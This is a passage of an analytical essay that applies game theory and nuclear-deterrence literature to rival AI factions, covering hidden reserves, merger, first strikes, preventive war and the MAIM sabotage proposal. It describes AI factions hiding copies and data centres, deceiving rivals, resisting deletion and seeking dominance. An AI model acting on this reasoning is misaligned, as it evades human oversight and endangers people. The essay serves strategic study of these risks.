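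Each side may also keep a hidden reserve. A faction made of software can leave copies of itself almost anywhere, and even one that intends to honour the deal may want insurance against a rival that does not. *AI 2027* expects both sides to have hidden data centres, but argues that the successor would hunt them down once it controlled most of the hardware. It also estimates that a secret cluster with 5% of the original computing power could do research only about 5% as fast. This makes a secret research programme somewhat less worrying, since research needs a lot of computing power, but it is much less reassuring about a hidden stock of biological weapons.

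### Disagreement over terms

The factions may never get as far as a handover. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. If neither learns right away what the other has done, both may do so, and their demands then total 120%. The ability to make binding promises causes the problem here. Clifton suggests adding a fallback to each commitment so that the parties bargain again if their demands clash.

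Secrets make it harder to set the weights, because a fair share depends partly on who would win a war. Suppose A has a hidden weapon that would entitle it to a larger share, but B could build a defence if A revealed it. The two could design the successor to give A more if the weapon proves to be real, and to stop B from using what it learns. Clifton notes that if agents can disclose information conditionally in this way and bind themselves to the result, there is always an equilibrium that wastes nothing. The difficulty is whether real factions could meet those two conditions.

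Early AI systems might well be unable to merge. The timing problem Clifton raises about proving intentions is worse for a merger, because designing a complete successor is likely to be harder than starting a war. Even very advanced factions could struggle to merge because of the resources needed to simulate a complex rival, which Clifton also mentions.

Some goals leave little room for compromise. If A wants as many paperclips as possible and B wants none, any gain for one is a loss for the other, so they cannot both benefit from saving resources on arms. A faction that wants to stay in power itself cannot get that from a merged successor, even one that faithfully pursues its other aims.

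Gatlen proposes a lottery that avoids combining goals. Suppose a war has a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of being won by the stronger, and a 10% chance of being won by the weaker. They could instead agree to delete one at random, with the stronger surviving 80% of the time and the weaker 20%. This doubles each one's chance of survival. But somebody has to make the loser accept its deletion, and Gatlen sees no third party that could.

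### Whether cheap coordination would lead to merger

The forum post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* presents the optimistic view, predicting that AIs will coordinate much more easily than humans do and on a larger scale, for instance by combining their goals. Competition might reinforce this, because AIs that merge save on weapons and can outgrow those that cannot. Even AIs with no explicit goal function could negotiate a compromise and train a successor to follow it. Dai even suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

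Dai's post also gives a reason to expect the process to stop early. Minds that cannot merge might instead rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal, with a trusted third party checking that everyone does so. When only two groups are left, there is no third party to check. The result could be a standoff between two large factions, each formed by earlier agreements.

Rivals might also stay separate because AIs may get better at coordination only gradually. An AI somewhat better than humans at making agreements might be able to police a treaty long before it could safely merge with a rival into a single successor. Greater intelligence would not necessarily make merging safer, because it helps a faction deceive as well as detect deception. Much depends on which of these abilities improves faster. There is no direct evidence about that for AIs at this level, since the theorems about program equilibrium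 concern simple programs and *AI 2027* is fiction.

Merger looks most likely when the factions have similar designs, the standoff drains their resources, and no faction is in a hurry. But that drain also makes war tempting, so the factions may fight before they learn how to merge.

### Between standoff and merger

Rivals can make a standoff less wasteful and dangerous without merging. A hotline, like the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, lets one side explain an accident before the other responds. Dividing territory gives both sides a clear boundary to respect. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a 2026 scenario written with the team behind *AI 2027*, three AIs divide space, one getting 50% and the others 25% each. The two AIs hostile to human control get more than their strength would justify because the third, which is loyal to the United States, is more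 averse to war.

Lower caps on forces save more, but they are harder to police. A side that secretly keeps 20 extra missiles gains only 2% if the cap is 1,000, but ends up with three times as many as its rival if the cap is 10. Factions might therefore agree to cut their arsenals sharply and still refuse to disarm completely.

Inspection makes lower caps possible. *AI 2027* discusses several inspection methods for a treaty between states, and most would carry over to AI factions. Inspectors can most easily confirm that chips are switched off, but their owner then can't use them. To keep the chips in use, the parties could instead seal each one in a tamper-resistant box with a device that reports what the chip is computing. Both sides would have to help design these devices and supervise their installation. In the 2026 scenario the technology is not ready in time, so the parties begin by shutting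 down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power.

Cooperation of this sort could help a rival improve. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that some techniques for making AI safer also make it more capable. Successful arms control can also weaken the case for a merger. In the earlier example, if inspections cut each side's arms spending from 10 units to 2, the highest risk of betrayal A would accept in a merger falls from about 17% to about 3%.

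The factions could go further and build a common enforcer. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes placing computing resources under an international organisation while every member state keeps significant means to monitor and halt dangerous AI development worldwide. AI factions with such an arrangement would still be in a standoff if each could stop the others, or the organisation itself, on its own.

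In the 2026 scenario, the three AIs design an enforcer, also called Consensus-1, to uphold their division of space, and it comes to run on most of the world's AI chips. The three remain separate systems with separate goals, but they have unified in Bostrom's sense if none of them can break the agreement and get away with it.

The enforcer's share of the hardware is only a rough guide to when a faction loses its independence. Suppose the enforcer controls 60% and two factions control 20% each. If one of the smaller factions still has a hidden arsenal that could ruin anyone who tried to coerce it, it can leave the treaty when it likes, and the standoff continues. If the enforcer can find and destroy that arsenal, the faction has lost its independence, even if it keeps its territory and nobody has announced a merger.

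## Surviving a first strike and being able to retaliate

A hidden arsenal keeps a faction independent only if enough of it would survive an attack to hurt the attacker. During the Cold War, everyone knew that retaliation by either side would destroy cities full of people. It is harder to say what retaliation could destroy that an AI faction could not simply replace.

### What an AI faction could lose

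An AI faction needs chips to run on, power stations to supply them and factories to replace them. It may value copies of itself, and it has goals in the wider world, such as making something or keeping certain people safe.

Software is the easiest of these to protect, because a faction can hide copies of itself almost anywhere. But a stored copy does nothing until a computer runs it. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and give off heat. Factories that make advanced chips are few and take years to build. After a war that destroyed most chips and chip factories, a faction might have many intact copies of itself but only enough hardware to run a few.

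As in the earlier example of arms spending, losing hardware would do little to deter a patient faction that could rebuild. Its rival might therefore have to keep enough weapons to destroy new factories as they were built.

Some goals give a rival more to threaten. If a faction wants to protect a particular group of people, retaliation could destroy something that no backup can restore. A faction that only wants to make as many paperclips as possible has nothing irreplaceable to lose. Its worst outcome is a world without paperclips, and surrendering might lead to that anyway.

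### What has to survive

Backups may save a faction, but to retaliate it needs surviving weapons, a working system that can identify the attacker, and a link between the two. The system that orders retaliation could be much simpler than the faction it protects and would not need a data centre, though a simple system that responds automatically brings its own dangers.

Nuclear powers try not to depend on any one weapon or communications link, as the policy analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani explain in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. The United States keeps missiles in silos, on submarines and on bombers, while Russia and China also move missiles around on trucks. Britain, however, has only submarines. Nuclear powers also build communications networks that use different frequencies and software. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) notes that in 1990 the United States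 and the Soviet Union agreed to give priority to "highly survivable systems", so that neither would have an incentive to strike first.

An AI faction made of identical copies would find this kind of variety harder to achieve, because all the copies share the same flaws. Suppose a faction has 20 hidden missile sites and its rival has to destroy every one. If the rival has an independent 95% chance of destroying each site, its chance of destroying all 20 is only about 36%. To reach 95% overall, it would need a chance of about 99.7% at each site. But if all 20 sites run the same software, and the rival is 95% sure it has found a flaw that disables them together, its chance of disabling all 20 is 95%. The faction could use several different designs, but their goals might diverge.

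### When a first strike pays

Suppose a faction gets 1 if it disarms its rival and takes everything, and 0 if its rival disarms it. Continuing the standoff is worth *s*. An attack that fails to disarm the rival is worth −*D*, because the rival retaliates. If the attack has a chance *p* of succeeding, it is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*D* on average. This is more than *s* only if

*p* > (*s* + *D*)/(1 + *D*).

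The table gives the chance of success that an attacker needs.

| Loss from a failed attack, *D* | Standoff worth 0.5 | Standoff worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | 75% | 95% |
| 9 | 95% | 99% |
| 99 | 99.5% | 99.9% |

A government might well consider nuclear retaliation nine times as bad as victory would be good. If it values victory at 1 and the standoff at 0.5, it needs a more than 95% chance of disarming its rival before an attack makes sense. Few military plans are that likely to succeed, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target.

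For the paperclip faction, *D* cannot be more than 0, since no outcome is worse for it than having nothing. It would attack whenever it had a better than even chance of success. *D* can be negative if a failed attack leaves the attacker with something. Suppose the faction loses ten years of output to retaliation, after which the standoff resumes. If it discounts the future by 0.1% a year, the failed attack is still worth about 0.495 to it, almost as much as the 0.5 it had before. About a 1% chance of success is then enough to make attacking worthwhile.

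The thresholds for large values of *D* therefore apply only to a party with something irreplaceable to lose. To restrain any other faction, its rivals would have to rely more on denial, hiding their forces so well that an attack would almost certainly fail. The faction would also be easier to restrain if it were nearly satisfied with what it had. If half the available resources gave it 90% of what it could want, it would need a 90% chance of success to justify an attack, even if it feared no retaliation.

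Nuclear strategists disagree about how much a partly successful attack is worth. According to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, most academics think that destroying 90% of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long been to limit the damage anyway, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Limiting the damage reduces *D*. If *D* falls from 9 to 3, the threshold for a standoff worth 0.5 falls from 95% to 87.5%. A faction that could limit the damage from retaliation would therefore have more reason to attack, even if it were no better at finding hidden weapons.

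### Fear of being struck first

So far the attacker has compared attacking with a continued standoff. But if it holds back, the rival may attack.

Let *D* be 9, and suppose whichever faction strikes first has a 90% chance of disarming the other. A first strike is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, which is less than the 0.5 from the standoff, so neither faction attacks if it is sure the other will not. The victim of a first strike gets 0 nine times in ten, and one time in ten it retaliates and both suffer a war worth −9, so its average payoff is −0.9.

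Suppose A thinks there is a chance *r* that B is about to strike. The expected value of waiting is then 0.5(1 − *r*) − 0.9*r* for A, which drops below 0 once *r* is more than about 0.36. Above that point, A does better to attack if it can still strike first, even if it wants nothing that B has.

B can reason the same way. It may not want to attack, but if it thinks A is frightened enough to strike, it has a reason to strike first. A may realise this and become more frightened. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed this problem in 1960 as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

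Better-hidden forces make both sides less likely to attack out of fear of being attacked. If a first strike had only an 80% chance of success, A would have to believe the chance of an attack was above 65% before striking became the better choice. If the chance of success were 50%, that threshold would rise above 90%. A faction may therefore have reason to welcome its rival's secure second strike, since a rival that expects to survive an attack can wait out a false alarm.

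Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) turned Schelling's idea into a formal model in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*. Two groups repeatedly decide whether to attack or stay peaceful. Let *F* be what a group gets from a surprise attack on a peaceful rival, *W* what each gets if both attack at once, and *S* what a peaceful group gets if its rival attacks it. *F* is the largest of the three and *S* the smallest. If each group knows exactly how much peace is worth to the other, they can keep the peace as long as it is worth at least *F*.

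The condition becomes stricter if each group has its own slightly different estimate of what peace is worth. Each then has to guess whether the other's estimate is low enough to make it attack. When the groups are equally strong, peace survives this kind of doubt only if it is worth more than

*F* + *W* − *S*.

The additional term, *W* − *S*, is the gain from attacking a rival that will attack anyway. It matters even when the groups' estimates are almost perfect. In the example with the 90% chance of disarming, *F* is 0, *S* is −0.9 and the standoff is worth 0.5. Peace would hold under slight doubt only if a simultaneous attack gave each group a payoff below −0.4.

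More weapons can therefore make war more likely, even though they also make war worse for everyone. The numbers below are invented but follow the model's pattern.

| Weapons | *F* | *W* | *S* | Peace must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Moderately destructive | 3 | 0 | −6 | 9 |
| Extremely destructive | −19 | −20 | −21 | −18 |

If peace is worth 7, it holds with few weapons, fails with moderately destructive ones and holds again with extremely destructive ones. Moderately destructive weapons reduce the reward for a surprise attack from 4 to 3, but they hurt the victim far more, so each side is more afraid of being the victim. With extremely destructive weapons, the side that strikes first fares almost as badly as the side that strikes second. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest this is one reason why nuclear weapons may have helped to prevent a superpower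 war while semi-automatic rifles seem to have fuelled civil wars in Africa.

AI factions could end up in the dangerous middle of this table. A weapon that shut down a rival's systems within minutes without affecting the attacker's own would hurt the victim much more than the attacker. Both sides would be safer without it, or with weapons so destructive that surprise hardly mattered.

In the model, peace may also hold when one group is much stronger, even where two equal groups would fight. The stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker group gains little by launching one. The weaker group still needs enough weapons to deter the stronger one from attacking. In separate work, Chassang and Padró i Miquel consider one side acquiring defensive weapons. These can make their owner more willing to attack because they limit the other side's retaliation.

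*The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) presents a model in which fear of an aggressive rival makes a player more aggressive only when losses from conflict are small and moving first is a large advantage. Otherwise the player tends to back down, as in Chicken. AI factions might well rebuild quickly after a war, which could keep their losses small, so the case in which fear leads to aggression is the more worrying one.

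### A race without a second strike

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in a race to build AGI. Two players each decide when to deploy their system. Let *q* be the chance that the first system deployed is safe, *V* the prize for deploying a safe one, *I* the cost of deploying it, and *K* the damage that an unsafe one does to each player. If the loser of the race gets nothing, then

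- the first to deploy expects *qV* − (1 − *q*)*K* − *I*;
- the other expects −(1 − *q*)*K*.

The expected damage is the same for both, so it cancels out of the comparison. Going first is better than going second whenever *qV* exceeds *I*, however large *K* is.

For example, suppose the prize is 100, the chance of safety 50%, the damage 500 and the cost 10. The first player expects −210 and the second −250, so each would rather go first, even though both would get 0 if neither deployed. Tan calls this the "suicide region". With these numbers, it covers every prize between 20 and 520, because above 20 a player would rather go first than second, and below 520 it expects to lose by deploying. Doubling the damage to 1,000 raises the upper limit to 1,020 but leaves the lower limit at 20, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the region without giving either player a reason to stop.

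In Tan's version of a nuclear standoff, a player that holds back survives. Retaliation therefore harms only the player that strikes, so a worse war makes a first strike less attractive. The formula for this case is the first-strike condition above with *s* = 0 and no cost of preparing the attack. Tan sees no credible second strike in the AGI race because whoever succeeds would dominate the loser in every field. A Lowy Institute article on the same argument calls the hope that deterrence will save us a "comforting delusion".

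The damage cancels out only if the other player is certain to deploy. Tan states this assumption, treating the rival's acceleration as the default once a race has begun. If the rival would deploy only with probability *r*, waiting is worth −250*r* in the example, and going first is better only if *r* is above 84%. The suicide region is thus an extreme case of Schelling's problem where each side is sure the other will move. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the players choose before the race starts and mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first.

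Tan's assumption that the winner takes everything fits poorly once several advanced AIs exist. If they are in a standoff, each has survived the arrival of the others, and none can dominate the rest at will. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that if deterrence still works after one state has built superintelligence, then superintelligence has not given that state a decisive advantage, and that if military gains come gradually, other states can keep up. In a standoff with secure second-strike forces, a faction that holds back also avoids the retaliation that an attack would provoke, so the harm from war still counts against attacking when the faction compares the two options.

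Tan's result could still apply if a new technology seemed to offer its first owner the same total victory that Tan expects from AGI. It could also apply if factions became convinced that war was coming anyway and would ruin everyone no matter who started it. A faction would then face the same ruin whether it struck or waited, so even a small advantage from striking first could be reason enough to strike. Tan's remedies are to penalize whoever deploys an unsafe system and to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. Both need a regulator or an enforceable treaty, which rival AI factions may not have.

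### Whether advanced AI would expose hidden forces

All these calculations depend on how likely a disarming strike is to succeed. The best available evidence concerns states' nuclear forces. Submarines and mobile missiles survive mainly because nobody can find them all, and some analysts think AI will change that.

*Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2025) reviews a 2023 book of the same name by Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND. Geist disagrees with analysts such as Rose Gottemoeller, who thinks that sensors everywhere, combined with powerful data analysis, are already making retaliatory forces vulnerable. Predictions of this kind have a poor record. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force expected that the military would be able to track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface within the first quarter of the 21st century. That period is over, and submarines and mobile missiles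 are still very hard to find.

Geist gives two reasons why better computers may not solve the problem of locating an enemy's forces. First, sensor data may be wrong, or the enemy may have falsified it. An attacker needs a theory of which data to ignore, but cannot test that theory with data it has no reason to trust. The second reason comes from the theory of computation. More data rules out more false pictures of where the forces are, but checking every observation against all the others can take so much computing that the answer arrives too late.

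Lin cautions that the computational argument applies to the worst case, and that many real situations may be easier. Approximate answers can also be much quicker to compute, and may be good enough for ordinary battles. They would be less useful for a disarming strike, where finding 19 of 20 submarines could still mean losing dozens of cities.

AI may also help the side that is hiding by controlling decoys and producing false signals. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), another review, highlights Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which are deception systems built for this purpose. According to Lin, the hiding side also has an advantage because it knows its own equipment and can test its countermeasures on it, while the attacker has to guess what those countermeasures will be.

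Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach a similar conclusion by examining the forces one by one. Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar, the oceans are getting noisier, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. AI could considerably narrow the search for missile trucks by examining the satellite pictures that people can't get through, but the defender can put netting over roads, use dummy trucks and drive faster. Missile defence has to tell hundreds of warheads apart from cheap decoys and stop them in under 30 minutes. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are least certain about attacks on the computer networks that pass on orders, where AI could help either side.

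In the most recent case for concern, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been too expensive, rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the country with the missiles can overwhelm any shield by building more of them. Pimpale suggests that AI-assisted research might cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country far ahead in AI could then afford huge networks of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, while its rival still paid the old prices. If the interceptor's price fell to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, building more missiles would no longer help.

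That forecast depends on a large gap in AI ability. If both sides had equally good AI, the missile might cost $100,000 and the interceptor $1 million, and the defender would keep its ten-to-one advantage. Rival AI factions of similar strength would be closer to this case. If Pimpale is right, they have more reason to fear falling behind than to fear advanced AI itself.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument also depends on restraints that AI factions may lack. They doubt that a president would risk the country on a machine's claim to have found every Chinese weapon, and they expect bureaucracies to be slow to turn a breakthrough into a war plan. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders thought the public would not accept it. An AI faction has no voters, and might trust its own calculations more than a president would trust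 them. It would still face the same physical obstacles, such as the size and opacity of the oceans.

Belief in a coming breakthrough could be dangerous even if hidden forces remained safe. Horowitz (2026) thinks that nuclear-armed states are less likely to use AI in ways that could make a crisis escalate at machine speed if they are confident that they could retaliate after a first strike. A nervous state might also disperse its weapons and let junior officers launch them, which protects the arsenal but makes accidents more likely. AI factions would face similar choices.

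Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the main question is whether the threatened side can adapt as fast as the threat grows. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times much better at tracking Soviet submarines than the Soviets were at hiding them, but it was never good enough at tracking them for a disarming strike. A rival would have plenty of warning if an attacker put millions of new sensors in the ocean, but it might have none if the attacker only got better at interpreting data it already had.

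## Growth and breakthroughs that upset the balance

A faction whose weapons are safe today may expect them to be vulnerable next year, because its rival is growing faster or is close to a breakthrough. It then has a reason to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

### Why a declining faction might attack

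Suppose A and B are equally strong and each has half of a total output of 100. Next year, B's chance of winning a war will rise from 50% to 80%. A war at any time would permanently destroy 20% of output. If A attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 80 = 40. If A waits, B can expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 from a war next year, so B will accept no less than 64, which leaves A with at most 36. A will therefore attack now if it is patient.

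Both would prefer a deal in which B lets A keep 45 forever, since each expects only 40 from fighting now. But the deal leaves B with 55, and next year B could get 64 by going to war. A knows this, so it has no reason to believe B's promise, even if B means it today.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this kind of war. Peace breaks down when power shifts by more, from one period to the next, than the two sides together save by not fighting. Let *Δ* be the rise in the stronger side's chance of winning, and *d* the share of output that war permanently destroys. If both sides are patient, the declining side attacks whenever

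*Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war destroys 20% of output, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough, and if it destroys 10%, the threshold is about 11 points. If war destroys half of output, no shift is large enough, because the chance of winning cannot rise by more than 100 points.

The threshold is much lower for factions that can rebuild. Suppose war between two equal factions cuts output by 30% for ten years, and each discounts the future by 1% a year. A shift of about 3.5 points within a year would then be enough to make the declining side attack, compared with about 44 points if the damage were permanent.

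Slow shifts are easier to survive because the rising side can pay compensation along the way. In the first example, suppose B's chance of winning rises evenly from 50% to 80%, and B can give A everything it produces in the meantime. If both discount the future by 10% a year, these payments can keep the peace as long as the shift takes at least about seven months. At 1% a year the shift has to take more than six years, and at 0.1% about 65 years, because a few years of payments mean little to a very patient faction. B might also refuse to pay, since A could spend the money on weapons.

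Similar trouble can arise when a concession changes the balance of power. Fearon showed that a rising side can keep demanding a little more without causing a war, as long as each small concession shifts power only slightly. Powell adds that war can follow if one concession causes a large jump in power, as giving up a mountain pass might. The jump has to be at least *d*/(1 − *d*), the same threshold as before. For AI factions, giving up the only factory able to make advanced chips could cause such a jump.

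Better information does not solve this problem. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims. A few days before the war, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East. Inspections could also make AI factions more willing to fight if the results confirmed that one faction was about to pull ahead.

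In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) apply this reasoning to states. They consider preventive war especially plausible if the country about to build AGI cannot credibly commit to not dominating the others. A faction could avoid this problem by sharing its breakthrough, since it would then have no future advantage to make promises about. But it would have to value peace more than its lead.

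The rising side can also start a war, although these models suggest that it should wait. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) cites Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states that went to war.

### When a small lead stays small

How much power shifts depends on how fast the factions are improving. Suppose two factions' capabilities double at the same steady rate, but one reaches every level some time before the other. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

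2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

| Lead | Doubling every year | Every 4 months | Every month | Every week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.17 | 2 |
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.19 | 2 | about 20 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 2.8 | 64 | about 70 million |

If capabilities double every four months, a one-month lead makes the leader only 19% more capable than its rival, and the gap stays at 19% as long as growth continues at that rate. If capabilities double every week, the same lead makes the leader about 20 times as capable.

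A burst of rapid progress can create a temporary gap. Suppose both factions' capabilities double weekly for the same length of time, but one faction starts a month later. The leader is 20 times as capable for part of that time, and its advantage shrinks once its growth slows and the other catches up. The follower may survive if the leader cannot win a war in those few weeks. But if the follower sees the burst coming, it has the motive for preventive war that Powell describes.

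Small differences in growth rates also compound. If one faction doubles every 12 months and its rival every 13, the first doubles relative to the second every 13 years. If the doubling times are 12 and 13 days, the same gain takes about five months.

The ratio between two factions' capabilities does not by itself determine either side's chance of winning. A faction with 20 times its rival's research output might still be unable to find the rival's submarines, while a 19% lead could be decisive if it happened to include the one discovery that made them detectable.

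### Whether one AI could pull away

The largest gaps in capability would come from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and then uses its greater ability to improve it further. To pull far ahead this way, an AI needs each improvement to make the next one easy enough for the process to continue, and the cycle must be much shorter than its lead time over rivals. It must then use its greater intelligence to win militarily before the others go through the same process.

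Suppose a system's ability, *A*, grows at a rate proportional to *Aʳ*, where the exponent *r* represents the returns to self-improvement. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio between two rivals' abilities stays fixed. If *r* is ½, ability grows with the square of time. A system with a one-month head start is then four times as capable as its rival after the rival's first month of work, but only 17% ahead after the rival's first year and 2% ahead after ten years.

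If *r* is 2, the formula gives infinite ability at a definite date. Real systems would reach physical limits first, but the gap between leader and rival could become enormous before then. A leader one month ahead would be twice as capable as its rival a month before that date, and 11 times as capable three days before it.

Some evidence suggests that the returns are too weak to produce a runaway lead. The performance of today's AI systems improves with computing power according to a power law, so each further improvement of the same size requires several times the resources of the last. Training methods have also improved at a fairly steady rate while the research effort behind them has grown quickly, which is consistent with diminishing returns. This evidence is indirect, because nobody has yet measured the returns when AI does all the research.

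The cycle may also be slow. Training a new leading model has often taken three to six months. If each generation takes four months and the follower is a month behind, the leader is one generation ahead for one month in every four and level the rest of the time. The factions would need more chips and power stations, which take months or years to build however capable the designer is. But an AI that could learn new skills without retraining, or improve the software around its main model, might complete a cycle much faster.

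The opposing case rests on the scale of automated research. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, use "intelligence recursion" to mean AI research and development that runs entirely without humans. They argue that a country might scale this up so far that a rival only months behind would be left "in the dust". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. If AI capabilities grew ten times faster, a four-month doubling time would fall to about 12 days, and a one-month lead would put the leader ahead by a factor of 5.7 instead of 1.19.

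On current evidence, when rivals start out close together, weak returns and slow cycles seem more likely than a runaway lead, but not so much more likely that a faction could rely on them. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also expects progress to come in many small, uneven steps. An AI far better than its rival at biology might be only slightly better at strategy, and its discoveries would still need testing and manufacture.

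Even a large lead in research takes time to use. A cyberattack would probably be the quickest way to use it. The leader might delete a rival's software, or introduce small errors that spoil the rival's next training run without revealing why. A lead measured in months would probably end before the leader could accumulate enough wealth or political influence to matter. The weaker factions might also combine against the leader, and any of them might steal its discoveries. Theft is especially effective because a copied AI model works as well as the original.

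### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) offer the closest thing to a detailed plan for stopping a rival from pulling ahead, though they wrote it for states rather than AI systems. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Under MAIM, a state that tries to achieve sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

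The argument for deterrence is that a state with a superintelligence could use new weapons to dominate its rivals, or could lose control of the AI, which would itself endanger them. Rivals would have a strong reason to stop the project in either case, and knowing this should discourage anyone from starting it.

The sabotage would range from secretly spoiling training runs to physically destroying AI infrastructure. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this is feasible because leading AI projects need huge data centres whose heat makes them hard to hide underground. Security at most AI companies is also poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

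Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect these threats to remain stable without some upkeep. Rivals would have to agree on an escalation ladder, so that a minor act of sabotage served as a warning instead of starting a war. They would watch each other's projects and state which developments they could not accept. They would also build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals took it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Inspections could eventually replace some of the spying. The plan is temporary, meant to give states some years to move to a more verifiable arrangement.

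MAIM is closer to deterrence by denial than by punishment, because the sabotage is meant to make the bid fail. Mazarr objects that MAIM inverts the logic of a secure second strike by making readiness to strike first part of the system.

### Objections to MAIM

Critics doubt that anyone would know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in many small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. *Refining MAIM*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that this kind of enforcement depends on there being some level of AI progress that others can detect and interrupt in time.

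Hardware is the easiest thing to watch, but it may be a poor guide to a rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost much less to develop than leading American models. Its developers credited better algorithms, among other things, and senior US officials said the model had surprised them. Watching hardware could also cause false alarms, because a country that buys large numbers of chips for ordinary cloud computing might look as if it were about to build a superintelligence.

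Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state crosses a reasonably clear line when a huge fleet of AIs begins designing the next generation without human involvement. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have said that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be.

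This reply works only if recursion is slow enough to interrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, by most projections, recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. If it took days or weeks, they would rely on transparency measures to enforce an earlier limit. The plan therefore applies best when recursion is fast enough to threaten the balance of power but slow enough for rivals to notice it, decide what to do and act.

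The attacks might also fail. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state could rebuild its data centres, spread training over many sites or move the work underground. It could also deter the sabotage by threatening to retaliate, perhaps even with nuclear weapons. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

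Other critics, whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, object that a state may have little to lose by continuing its project under threat of sabotage, because losing the project to sabotage is not much worse than giving it up voluntarily. Suppose success is worth 100, an attempt uses resources worth 10, and the attempt has a 20% chance of escaping sabotage. The expected gain is then 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so the state makes the attempt. Sabotage alone deters it only if the chance of escape is below 10%. Otherwise its rivals have to threaten a further punishment when sabotage succeeds, which in this example must set the state back by more than 12.5.

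Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would be useful even against a state that kept going. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow the work down. If it also refused to negotiate after several warnings, its rivals would know what it intended and could consider stronger measures.

The most serious objection is that MAIM could encourage attacks on harmless projects. Even a suspected breakthrough could set off what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A project that succeeds before anyone attacks it might also be able to block every later attack, so rivals could think it reckless to wait for better evidence. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

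Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than their plan. Even without MAIM, a country with a weak AI programme might prefer war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rival's work. They argue that agreed warnings and inspections would make such a war less likely. This is a fair defence of the upkeep measures but a weaker one of the threats themselves, since states could exchange information without preparing to sabotage each other.

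Some critics would prefer to make attacks pointless. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while dispersing and protecting their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Greater resilience should reduce the fear of being struck first, but it would also protect a project that was about to upset the balance. It therefore suits gradual progress, while sabotage becomes more attractive if someone might suddenly pull ahead.

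### How MAIM would change if the rivals were AIs

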